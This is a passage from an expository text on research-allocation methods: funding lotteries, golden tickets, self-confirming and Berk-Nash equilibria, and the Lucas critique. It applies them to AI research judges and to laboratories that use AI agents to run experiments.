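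Trials can also test whether a lottery chooses better research than a panel does. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, show how much the available sample depends on the outcome being measured. A call that receives 100 applications with three investigators each provides 300 people for a study of applicant diversity. If 10% of the applications succeed, it provides only ten projects for a study of productivity. A trial that measured major breakthroughs would need far more projects and many more years.

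### Projects chosen by a jury and by lot

The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" program, which funded risky research in Germany, offers a small test of what reviewers add. Starting in 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation drew the same number by lottery. The lottery included the jury's choices, so it sampled all the eligible proposals.

Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects in each group produced publications. Both groups were funded, so this comparison tests the jury's choices and not the effect of funding. It suggests that the jury was not much better than chance at picking productive projects from the eligible ones. The measure is crude, though, because a project with one minor paper counts the same as one with ten important ones. The program also funded only 183 projects from 2013 to 2021, including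 those from before the lottery. If each group had 60 projects, for example, the margin of error for the difference would be about 18 percentage points either way.

Austria's 1000 Ideas program also combines jury selection with a lottery. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) evaluated it for the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*. The FWF made 107 awards through the program from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025. An international jury assesses anonymous proposals and recommends some for immediate funding. The FWF then uses sealed letters to draw a similar number at random from the others the jury considers worthy.

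The program seems to produce more varied results than the FWF's standard grants. After accounting for other differences, the standard deviation of a field-adjusted citation measure was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas projects and 2.45 for standard ones. Winning an award had no clear effect on average citations. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.51 on a measure that averaged about 1.6, with a standard error of 0.37, so a sizable benefit is still possible. In a survey, 21% of award holders said that a major approach or hypothesis had failed. Excluding the 45% who said their projects were still running, the share was 38%.

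These estimates don't use the lottery. Too few proposals reached the draw to compare its winners and losers reliably, so Vingre and colleagues compared all funded applicants with all unfunded ones. They adjusted for pre-award differences between the two groups, but the jury may still have chosen people whose work was about to change anyway.

Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, also argues that the lottery changes what gets funded. With the lottery, past citations mattered less, and signs of exploratory research, such as unusual combinations of fields, became more strongly associated with success. A lottery should reduce the role of past citations, but a fair draw can't favor exploratory researchers over others in the same pool. The stronger association with exploratory research therefore probably comes from chance or from how the analysis formed its groups.

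### Runners-up and golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The rule is meant to support promising work that only one reviewer recognizes, which averaging scores would hide. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used such a rule since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

Wang tested the reasoning on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so Wang could see how they did without accepting any at random. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and took the top papers from each ranking, up to 10% of the number the conference had accepted. Wang then compared their citation percentiles after two years with the expected result of a lottery among all the rejected papers.

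| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score (the runners-up) | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer (the golden ticket) | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The runners-up beat the golden-ticket papers by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. So the average score was still informative among papers that had already failed, while one reviewer's enthusiasm added little to it. A laboratory that draws lots instead of funding its runners-up would therefore probably get somewhat weaker projects, though it would learn from the randomization.

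This finding may not fully apply to research proposals, because reviewers of finished papers can see the results. Wang found citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The study also inferred golden tickets from scores, whereas a real reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully. Supporters of golden tickets hope to find rare breakthroughs, which may not show up in an average of citation percentiles.

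### A lottery among 100 research directions

Suppose the laboratory now has 100 possible directions instead of two. It funds the 20 that its judge ranks highest and draws 10 at random from the other 80. Each of the 80 has a one-in-eight chance of being drawn, so each direction drawn represents eight. If 3 of the 10 succeed, the estimated success rate among the 80 is 30%, so an estimated 24 of them would succeed with funding.

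If 12 of the top 20 also succeed, the records show 15 successes among 30 funded directions. A judge trained on those records without weights would estimate a 50% success rate for all directions. Weighting the other 3 successes by 8 gives (12 + 3 × 8)/100, or 36%.

The estimate for the lower 80 is very uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 percentage points, and an exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The top 20 succeeded 60% of the time, so we can't rule out from ten draws that the judge's ranking is worthless. Weighting also makes a retrained judge sensitive to luck, because one lucky success among the ten draws counts as eight.

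More draws reduce the standard error, but slowly. The laboratory would need 84 draws to bring it down to 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%, it would need about 40 directions from each group. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30%, it would need about 350 from each. At ten draws a month, the larger difference would take four months to detect and the smaller one almost three years.

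The draw can also measure the effect of full funding if the 70 directions that miss out receive basic support and the laboratory records their outcomes. If 7 of them succeed, or 10%, full funding raises the success rate by an estimated 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the lower 80, because the laboratory funds all of the top 20 and can't tell how they would have done with basic support alone. To find out, it would have to withhold full funding from a few of the top 20 at random.

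### When one project affects another

The calculations so far assume that funding one project doesn't change the results of the others. Competition and shared tools can make this assumption false in a lottery, just as they can at a funding cutoff. Suppose two agents are racing to prove the same theorem, and each has a 50% chance of proving it first. If one wins extra computing time in the lottery and its chance rises to 70%, the other's falls to 30%. Comparing the two would show an effect of 40 percentage points, although the laboratory gets one theorem either way.

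To measure such effects, a laboratory can randomize in two stages. It first draws lots among whole directions to decide how many of their projects will get extra support, and then draws lots among the projects in each direction. Suppose it has 20 directions and supports 80% of the projects in ten of them and 20% in the rest. The success rates might be:

| | Directions with 80% supported | Directions with 20% supported |
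|---|---|---|
| Supported projects | 55% | 35% |
| Unsupported projects | 40% | 20% |
| All projects | 52% | 23% |

In both lightly and heavily supported directions, supporting a project seems to raise its chance of success by 15 percentage points. But projects also do 20 points better when most of their neighbors have support, so moving a direction from light to heavy support raises its overall success rate by 29 points. An ordinary lottery within one direction would not detect most of that increase.

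This design needs many directions, because 20 directions provide only 20 independent tests of heavy support, however many projects each one contains. The directions must also be fairly separate. If a tool from one spreads to the others, the lightly supported directions benefit too, and the comparison understates the value of heavy support.

### What changes when agents run the experiments

Several limits on human funding lotteries, especially delay and small samples, are less severe when AI agents run many short experiments. If agents finish 100 experiments a day, a laboratory can collect the 350 it needs from each group in a week.

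Screening also matters less for experiments run by AI agents. The British Academy's lottery can't show whether reviewers are right about the 40% of applications that fail its threshold, because none of those enter the draw. A bad experiment by an agent might waste only a few hours of computing time, so a laboratory can enter almost every experiment it can afford and run safely. Nor does it have to persuade applicants to accept a lottery. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a survey of applicants in New Zealand, 25% considered randomization inappropriate for the grants in question, and support was lower for using it with other types of grant.

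A laboratory can also start two copies of the same AI agent on the same project and give extra computing time to only one. This comes close to observing the project's outcome both with and without support, which is impossible with a human team.

Short experiments can show whether a method improves a benchmark by the next day, but not whether a research direction will matter in five years. Many of them may also be variations on the same idea, because AI agents tend to propose similar projects. If 100 experiments test five ideas, with 20 for each, and results from the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as ten independent experiments.

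Interference could get worse, because agents that share code and notes can pass on a discovery within minutes. An agent without extra computing time might then succeed by copying one that had it. The laboratory could prevent this by isolating the agents during the trial, but the effect of support could be different once they started sharing again.

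## Finding false beliefs that a system's own choices never test

Without random trials, a research judge can underrate a direction indefinitely. The laboratory avoids that direction, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Economists call such a state a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it for games by two conditions:

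- Each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs about the others.
- Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened under other choices. Pierpaolo Battigalli independently introduced the concept in 1987 under the name "conjectural equilibrium" (Formenti 2026, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*).

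A Nash equilibrium is stricter than a self-confirming equilibrium because it requires correct beliefs about every action, including those nobody takes. In the standard theory, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but the reverse need not hold. For a laboratory choosing a research direction, the "other player" is nature. The choice is self-confirming if the direction looks best given the judge's estimates and those estimates correctly predict its results.

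Poorer feedback allows more false beliefs to survive. In Formenti's account, feedback confirms a belief if the belief predicts the same pattern of observations as the truth does. Suppose a laboratory runs ten projects a month and must put at least two in direction B. It puts two in B and eight in direction A, and records only its average number of successes per month, which is five. That average fits the truth, a 50% success rate in both directions, but it also fits 55% in A and 30% in B. The laboratory could therefore go on thinking B is much worse, even though it tries B every month. Separate records for A and B would expose the error.

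The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if players can observe their payoffs and their own choices don't affect how much they learn about the other players. The published tests of research judges come close to meeting this condition, since both papers in each pair exist whichever one the judge picks. A laboratory that runs only its favored direction is far from meeting it, because its choice determines which results it sees.

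### A trap with two directions

Suppose long experience has shown that A succeeds half the time. The judge estimates that B succeeds 40% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. The laboratory always picks A, and half of its projects succeed, as the judge forecast. Over a thousand projects, the laboratory gets 100 fewer successes than if it had picked B, but its records don't show the loss because it never tries B.

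By the judge's estimate, testing B on ten projects would produce four successes instead of five. If the test revealed the truth, the laboratory would gain 0.1 successes on each later project and make up for the lost success after ten more projects.

But the judge doesn't know the truth, so the value of the test depends on how likely the results are to change the judge's ranking. Suppose its 40% estimate carries as much weight as two successes in five earlier projects (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3). Six successes in the ten new projects would bring the total to 8 out of 15, just over half, and the laboratory would switch to B. Under this distribution, the chance of six or more successes is 28%. Averaged over all possible results, the test adds about 0.03 expected successes to each later project, so it is worthwhile if the laboratory expects to run at least 33 projects after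 the test.

Now suppose the estimate carries as much weight as 20 successes in 50 projects. Ten successes in a row would bring the total to 30 out of 60, which only ties with A. No result could make B look better than A, so the judge calculates that the test is worthless, even though the judge's estimate is just as wrong as before.

Running the test does not guarantee that the system will correct its false belief. If the true success rate is 60%, ten projects produce six or more successes only 63% of the time.

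### When a patient chooser still declines

This is a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces two slot machines and learns about each one only by playing it. In 1974, Michael Rothschild applied it to a seller trying out prices and showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn which price is best. After a few bad results at one price, the expected benefit of trying that price again can fall below the cost. The seller then stops trying it and never collects the evidence that might have reversed the decision.

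In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) simulated a choice between a safe option, worth as much as a 50% chance of success, and a new option with an unknown success rate. The discount factor δ is the weight the chooser gives to the next result relative to the current one, so a higher δ means more patience. The last two columns give the share of time the chooser spends on the better option, with later periods weighted less.

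| Initial estimate for the new option | True success rate | Share at δ = 0.5 | Share at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 51% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 39% |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 48% |

The first row shows the trap described above, with the estimate again counting as much as five earlier projects. The impatient chooser never tries the new option, while the patient one tries it but gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes. With a true success rate of 60%, the patient chooser eventually gives up in two cases out of three (0.4/0.6, by a standard result on random walks). In the second row, even the patient chooser never tries the new option, although it is much better than the safe one.

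The bottom two rows show the opposite mistake. A chooser that overrates an option picks it, gets poor results and eventually drops it. A chooser that underrates an option gets no such correction, so after many rounds, the errors left in a judge's ranking are likely to be mostly underestimates. Overestimates can still do harm, though. At δ = 0.9, the chooser that starts at 60% spends more time on the wrong option than the one that starts at 40%.

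Experiments suggest that people can lose money because of beliefs they haven't tested. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders lost money by knowingly refusing offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which offers responders would accept. Proposers typically played only about ten rounds, so they had little time to recover any money they lost by trying lower offers.

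### Sargent's government

The economist Thomas Sargent used self-confirming equilibrium to study inflation in his 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*. QuantEcon's online lecture *Self-Confirming Equilibria* works through the model with numbers.

In the model, unemployment averages 5% at any steady rate of inflation. Only unexpected inflation lowers it, by one percentage point for each point of surprise. The public forecasts policy correctly, so the surprises are random and average zero. The government, however, believes that unemployment depends on inflation itself and that it can permanently lower either one by accepting more of the other. It wants to minimize U² + *y*², where U is unemployment and *y* is inflation.

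Suppose the government starts with zero inflation, which is the best policy. It then re-estimates its model and resets its policy in each round.

1. Random surprises still lower unemployment whenever inflation happens to rise, so the government estimates that U = 5 − *y*. It chooses 2.5% inflation and expects 2.5% unemployment.
2. The public comes to expect 2.5% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5%. The new estimate is U = 7.5 − *y*, so the government raises inflation to 3.75%.
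3. Further rounds bring inflation to 4.4%, then 4.7%, and eventually 5%.

At 5% inflation, the estimate is U = 10 − *y*. The government expects 5% unemployment and gets it. It also believes that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 10%, when unemployment would in fact stay at 5%. The data never contradict this belief, because the government never again tries zero inflation.

The outcome also depends on a seemingly technical choice. If the government estimates how inflation varies with unemployment, instead of the reverse, and then inverts the equation, inflation settles at 10% in this example, even though the economy and the government's aims are the same.

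The government could reduce this error by deliberately varying its policy, but not by collecting more data under the same one. Suppose it announced an inflation target that varied at random, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, three times that of the surprises. The estimated effect of a point of inflation on unemployment would shrink from 1 point to 0.1, and average inflation would fall to 0.5%. The government's model would still be wrong, but the government would choose nearly the right policy.

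It is less certain how much of the real history this explains. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimate that changes in policymakers' beliefs, interacting with economic shocks, account for the rise and fall of postwar American inflation. Their explanation needs beliefs that keep changing. Fudenberg and Levine note that, according to the same three economists, a self-confirming equilibrium alone can't explain either the acceleration of inflation in the 1970s or its fall in the 1980s. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* adds that Sargent's book deliberately left out other plausible causes, such as unusual supply shocks.

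### When every available model is wrong

In the trap with two directions, the true success rate of B was at least among the possibilities the judge considered. The government had no such chance, because no version of its model was true. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the theory to choosers whose models may all be false. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each choice is best given the chooser's beliefs, and those beliefs put all their weight on the model or models closest to the truth. For a single chooser, the distance of model θ from the truth is:

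K(θ) = Σₐ σ(*a*) Σ_*y* Q(*y*|*a*) log[Q(*y*|*a*)/Q_θ(*y*|*a*)]

Here σ(*a*) is how often the chooser takes action *a*, Q(*y*|*a*) is the true probability of outcome *y* after that action, and Q_θ(*y*|*a*) is the probability under the model. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. An action the chooser never takes has a weight of zero, so a model's errors about it don't add to the total. When the set of models includes the truth, the result is a Nash equilibrium if the data rule out every alternative and a self-confirming equilibrium if they don't.

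Suppose a judge can represent B's success rate only as 30% or 60%, when the true rate is 45% and A's is 50%. The divergence from the true rate is 0.050 for the 30% model and 0.046 for the 60% model, so the judge settles on 60% and the laboratory works in B, the worse direction. After 450 successes in 1,000 projects, a judge that started with even odds would favor 60% over 30% by 62 to 1. More trials make the judge more confident in the wrong rate. This error is easier to catch than the earlier one, though, because comparing the 60% forecast with the 45% success rate shows that the model doesn't fit.

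Trying every option may not correct a false belief either. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises students after good performances and criticizes them after bad ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so students who did unusually badly tend to do better next time, and those who did unusually well tend to do worse. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. Using both regularly doesn't correct the mistake, because the instructor doesn't account for regression to the mean. A laboratory that replaced the agents working on a research direction after every bad month could wrongly conclude that the replacements caused the recovery.

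Formenti's master's thesis, dated August 2026, studies choosers who suspect that all their models are wrong. Such a chooser evaluates an action under model *q* by also considering other distributions *p*:

min over *p* of {E_*p*[*u*] + *c*(*p*, *q*)}

The first term is the expected payoff under *p*, and the second is a penalty that makes distributions far from *q* count for less. The chooser prepares for bad surprises but gives little weight to farfetched ones. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibrium actions, as in the older theory, but that greater caution has no consistent effect on that set without further assumptions.

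Caution could even stop the laboratory from testing B. Suppose the judge estimates that B's success rate is between 40% and 70%. The midpoint of 55% would favor B over A. Under an extreme version of Formenti's rule, the chooser would consider only the worst case, compare 40% with A's 50%, and always choose A. Caution makes sense when a laboratory commits most of its computing time, but it is a poor reason to refuse a ten-project test.

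### Comparison with performative stability

A performatively stable judge is one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged. Like a self-confirming equilibrium, it is a fixed point. The two concepts differ in what they compare and what they hold fixed:

| | Performative stability | Self-confirming equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Models, by their prediction error | Actions, by their expected payoff |
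| Holds fixed | The data from the current judge | The chooser's current beliefs |
| Requires of the forecasts | The best fit the available models allow | A match with everything observed |
| Requires of the choices | Nothing | The best choice given the beliefs |

A judge could therefore be stable even if the laboratory funded the projects the judge ranked lowest, but the result wouldn't be a self-confirming equilibrium. Stability and self-confirming equilibrium coincide if the laboratory always picks the direction with the highest forecast and the judge's forecasts match the frequencies in its own records. The trap with two directions meets both conditions.

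A stable judge is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it trains with log loss and the laboratory always follows its top choice. This is because the judge's average loss on the records equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus a quantity that doesn't depend on the model, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the divergence.

Retraining doesn't get a laboratory out of either state, because the new judge learns from data that the old judge's choices produced. When all the records come from A, every forecast for B fits them equally well. The loss is therefore flat with respect to that forecast, and the earlier theorem that retraining leads to a single stable judge doesn't apply, because it requires a bowl-shaped loss. The retrained forecast for B depends on where training started or on a default setting. A penalty that pulls unsupported scores toward zero would lower B's score further. A default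 above 50% for untested directions would lead the laboratory to try B, but this works by changing what the laboratory runs, and the laboratory could still stop the experiment too soon, after only a small amount of data.

### Checks for untested beliefs

A laboratory can start by listing every direction with no recent trials, the date of its last trial, and the number of actual results behind its current estimate. For each direction, it can then ask what observation would change the ranking. The table gives this observation for three neglected directions, assuming a test of ten projects and an alternative, A, that reliably succeeds half the time.

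| | Direction B | Direction C | Direction D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the estimate | 2 successes in 5 | 1 success in 5 | 20 successes in 50 |
| Estimated success rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Successes in ten needed to overtake A | 6 | 7 | Impossible |
| Chance of that, by the judge's estimate | 28% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Expected cost of the test | 1 success | 3 successes | 1 success |
| Later projects needed to justify the cost | 33 | About 1,170 | No number is enough |

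The laboratory should clearly test B first. For D, it should find out where the 50 results came from. If they are real and recent, a short test is pointless. But the judge may not have seen 50 results and may only be as confident as if it had, perhaps because many papers repeat the same opinion. In that case, the laboratory should give the estimate less weight and recalculate.

Getting evidence from other teams can take less work than running a new trial. Fudenberg and Levine point out that people in the same position can hold different beliefs, make different choices and each see results that confirm what they believe. A team working in B has results that a team working in A has never seen, so comparing records could end their disagreement. A laboratory whose researchers disagree will test some unpopular directions without planning to, and it loses those trials if everyone follows a single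 judge.

The laboratory should also reserve some trials for directions the judge ranks low, chosen by lottery as described earlier. The size of this reserve shouldn't depend on the judge's estimate of its value, because that estimate would be zero for a direction like D.

Some of these trials need to be large. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. If only one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, so ending monopolies looks disastrous. If both stopped, the investor would stay in both, and welfare per country would be 4 instead of about 3.3. A research direction that depends on shared tools could look just as bad in small tests, because isolated projects would fail even though a group large enough to build the tools might succeed.

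### Directions neglected for good reason

Most neglected directions are probably neglected for good reason. Expert reviewers in the *IdeaTaste* study gave poor odds of success to AI-generated proposals that matched no later paper. A laboratory that tested every neglected direction could waste most of its effort.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on how rare the good directions are and how many projects the laboratory will run later. Suppose one neglected direction in ten has a true success rate of 60%, the other nine have 30%, and A has 50%. Compared with running the same projects in A, testing each neglected direction on ten projects loses two successes in each weak direction and gains one in the good direction, for a net loss of 17. If the tests identify the good direction, the laboratory makes up this loss after running 170 more projects there. If only one direction in 100 is good,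 the net loss is 197 successes and making it up takes 1,970 projects. Agents that finish 100 short experiments a day would need about two days in the first case and three weeks in the second. A human team that runs a few projects a year would need decades to make up even the smaller loss.

These figures are optimistic because the tests can be wrong. If the laboratory requires six successes in ten projects, it will miss the good direction 37% of the time, and there is a 35% chance that at least one of the nine weak directions will pass by luck. It should therefore retest any direction that passes before moving many projects there. It can run fewer projects by stopping a test if the first five produce at most one success. This would end 53% of the tests of weak directions halfway through, but it would also wrongly drop the good direction 9% of the time.

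The objection is also partly a belief about directions that nobody has tried, so the laboratory can use its reserved trials to check it. If 50 randomly chosen directions all proved weak, and the tests were reliable, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the neglected directions were good. It could then reduce the reserve. However, Fudenberg and Levine note that periodic changes in the environment make it worthwhile to keep experimenting even after gathering a lot of evidence, which is a reason not to cut the reserve to zero.

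## Predicting payoffs after AI changes how research is done

A laboratory can test every research direction fairly and still rank them wrongly if AI later changes what experiments cost or how researchers carry them out. The test results are still accurate, but only for research as it was done before the change.

How well a research judge can use those results depends on what kind of model it is. A *reduced-form model* describes how observed inputs and outcomes are associated, but not the mechanism that links them. The published judges described earlier are reduced-form models because they learn which features of a proposal tend to accompany success. A *structural model* represents the mechanism, with parameters meant to stay fixed when policy changes. A structural model of research might have separate terms for a project's chance of success, the value of a success and the cost of the experiments.

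### Lucas's argument

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, aimed his 1976 critique at the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models predict the next state of the economy from the current one:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = F(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is the policy, ε is a random shock and θ is the parameters estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed *x* and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the rule the government follows, the parameters are θ(λ). A new rule therefore affects the economy directly, by changing *x*, and indirectly, by changing θ.

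His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, each seller sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When that price rises, the seller can't tell whether customers want more of the product or whether all prices are rising, and so produces a little more. Averaged over all sellers, this gives:

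output above trend = *k* × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so sellers expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to these years will find that output above trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The line fits well and implies that a steady 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend forever. But under that policy sellers come to expect 6%, and output returns to trend. The constant in the fitted line is minus half of expected inflation, so it moves from −1 to −3. The government in Sargent's inflation model makes the same mistake.

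The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, *k* depends on how much the general price level varies compared with the prices of individual products. If the two variances start out equal and the new policy triples the variance of the general price level, sellers learn that a rise in their own price usually reflects a rise in prices generally, and *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

A model can fail in this way and still forecast well in the short term. Lucas noted that forecasters often refitted their equations and shifted the constants to match recent errors. This kept the forecasts accurate without making the models any better at comparing policies. Retraining a research judge every month can keep it accurate in much the same way, so its recent accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform after the laboratory changes how it works.

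How people respond also depends on how long they expect a change to last. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit could have about seven times as much effect if firms expected it to come and go frequently as if they thought it permanent, because they would hurry to invest while it lasted. With a credit that lasted one year in every six, the ratio was about 4.5. Research teams might similarly hurry to use a month of cheap computing time. A laboratory that used such a month to predict the effect of a permanent price cut would probably overestimate it.

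### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas acknowledged that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. Ragnar Frisch wrote in the 1930s about "autonomous" relationships, which still hold when other parts of a system change. Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish how fast the car goes at each throttle setting, but that relationship can stop holding if part of the engine changes.

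Jacob Marschak then asked how much a government needs to know to predict the effect of a policy. He answered that it depends on the policy change, as Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. Suppose a government is considering a sales tax on some product.

- If it has levied the same tax before in similar conditions, it can look up what happened. It doesn't need a structural model.
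- If nobody has ever taxed the product, it needs to know how buyers and sellers respond to prices. It can learn this from past price changes, because to a buyer a tax is a price rise.
- If it only wants to know how a given price rise would affect buyers, it needs the buyers' response but not the sellers'.
- If the tax would vary at random, in an economy that has never faced such uncertainty, past data can't show how people would respond. Even a correct structural model of the old economy wouldn't be enough.

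A laboratory can apply the same test to AI. If AI only makes experiments cheaper, past changes in the price of computing time may show how researchers will respond. If agents work in ways that no human team has tried, the laboratory's situation is closer to the random tax.

### A cost cut that reverses the ranking

Suppose the payoff of a project is:

payoff = chance of success × value of success − number of experiments × cost per experiment

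| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 60% |
| Value of success | 100 | 150 |
| Experiments needed | 10 | 60 |

When each experiment costs 1, A's net payoff is 50 − 10 = 40 and B's is 90 − 60 = 30, so A is better. AI then cuts the cost to 0.2, which raises A's net payoff to 50 − 2 = 48 and B's to 90 − 12 = 78. B gains six times as much as A from the cut because it needs six times as many experiments. Other laboratories also notice this and move into B, which lowers the value of a success there from 150 to 80. B's net payoff falls to 48 − 12 = 36, so A is better again.

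The next table compares three models. The reduced-form model uses only the payoffs recorded before AI arrived. The cost model uses the formula and the new cost but assumes the value of a success stays the same. The response model also predicts what other laboratories will do.

| | A pays | B pays | Reduced-form model picks | Cost model picks | Response model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 30 | A | A | A |
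| After the cost cut | 48 | 78 | A (wrong) | B | B |
| After others crowd into B | 48 | 36 | A | B (wrong) | A |

The reduced-form model doesn't account for the cost cut. Correcting it the way Lucas's forecasters corrected theirs wouldn't help much. The laboratory would see that A's payoff was 48 instead of 40, add 8 to every score and predict 38 for B, which is 40 too low. If it ran no projects in B, it would never discover the error.

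The cost model accounts for the cost cut but not the crowding. In the last row it does worse than the reduced-form model, which picks the right direction by luck. Relative to the reduced-form model, the cost model gains 30 per project while B is uncrowded and loses 12 per project afterward. If the laboratory runs projects at a steady rate, the cost model does better overall unless the crowded period lasts more than two and a half times as long as the uncrowded one.

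A response model needs more information than either of the others. Suppose each rival team that enters B lowers the value of a success there by 5. If teams enter one at a time and stop when B's payoff no longer exceeds A's, ten will enter. The value will then be 100, and both directions will have a payoff of 48. If teams all decide at once without seeing one another's plans, 14 could enter, which would lower the value to 80. The laboratory therefore has to predict both how many teams will be interested and how quickly they will learn of one another's plans.

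Only the crowding resembles the process Lucas described, in which people change their decisions in response to new conditions. The cost cut is a change in technology, and Lucas noted that technology can make parameters drift for reasons unrelated to policy. Both changes do the same damage to a laboratory with a reduced-form judge. The crowding would also be performative if the laboratory's own forecast had drawn the other teams into B.

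### Does the critique matter in practice?

Economists accept Lucas's logic but disagree about how much it matters for real policy changes. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002), Rudebusch asked why simple models that predict the economy only from its own past often seemed stable over a period when studies showed that the US Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates. By one estimate, the Fed raised rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation before 1980 and by 1.53 points after 1987.

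Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and understood the central bank's policy. Halfway through each simulation, the policy changed by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had. Rudebusch then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the simulated data and used the Chow test, a standard check, to see whether its parameters had changed. The test typically detected a change about 6% of the time, and never more than 16%, compared with the false-alarm rate of about 5% expected with no policy change. The fitted parameters also moved very little.

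The policy changes were substantial, but they barely changed the simple models. That result depends on how strongly the economy reacts to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the reaction, the test detected the change up to 45% of the time. He also warned that a model that stayed stable through past policy changes might not stay stable through one outside historical experience.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reply that the usual tests are too weak to show that a model's parameters stay stable when policy changes. The Chow test assumes that the model's errors are equally large before and after the change. But better monetary policy makes the economy steadier, which shrinks the errors, and the test often misses changes in the parameters as a result.

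In their simulations, the standard test detected the change in the inflation equation only 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a version that allowed for unequal errors. For output, the detection rate rose from 3% to 17%, so even the better test usually missed the change. With US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in either equation, while a corrected test found breaks in both.

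Part of the disagreement is about the size of the policy change. Lubik and Surico's main simulations start from a policy so weak that the economy could follow more than one path, a case that Rudebusch deliberately excluded. When they simulated a milder change, the corrected test detected it in the inflation equation 23% of the time, compared with 10% for the standard test. The breaks in the US data may also have other causes. Heckman thinks the evidence that policy changes disturb fitted models is mixed at best, but has no doubt that the supply shocks of the 1970s disturbed them.

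Lubik and Surico have the better argument on testing, because a weak test that finds no change is poor evidence of stability. But Rudebusch found that the parameters themselves hardly changed, which is a good reason not to assume that every policy change makes a simple model unreliable.

A laboratory is likely to face a more severe version of the testing problem. Suppose it has 40 finished projects from before it adopted AI agents and 40 from after, and the true success rate has fallen from 50% to 35%. An ordinary comparison would detect this drop only a little more than a quarter of the time. Stability in one research direction would also be weak evidence of stability in another. In the earlier example, the cost cut adds 8 to A's payoff and 48 to B's, so a judge tested only on projects like those in A would seem far more stable than it was.

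### Small and large changes in AI use

A laboratory can't rebuild its judge every time it makes a small change. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) offers a way to tell when the old model is probably still good enough. In the paper's theory, the central bank sometimes switches between two ways of setting policy, or "regimes", and the public has to infer which one is in force from what the bank does.

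Any policy action has direct effects, which a model of the current regime can predict. It may also lead people to conclude that the regime has changed. They then revise their expectations and decisions, and the model's predictions fail. Leeper and Zha call an action "modest" if it is unlikely to change people's beliefs about the regime in this way. Their test divides the direct effect of the action by the standard deviation of such effects in normal times. If the result is near 2 or above, the action may not be modest.

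They found that many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this test, yet large enough to matter. They also found that a small, persistent change is more likely to make a model's predictions unreliable than a large, brief one.

Suppose AI agents run an average of 20 of a laboratory's 100 experiments each month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each month's number is independent of the others. The number they run in a year then has a standard deviation of 5 × √12, or about 17.

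| | Extra AI-run experiments | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 27 in one month, then back to normal | 7 | 1.4 for the month, 0.4 for the year |
| 23 every month for a year | 36 | 2.1 for the year |
| 90 in one month | 70 | 14 for the month |

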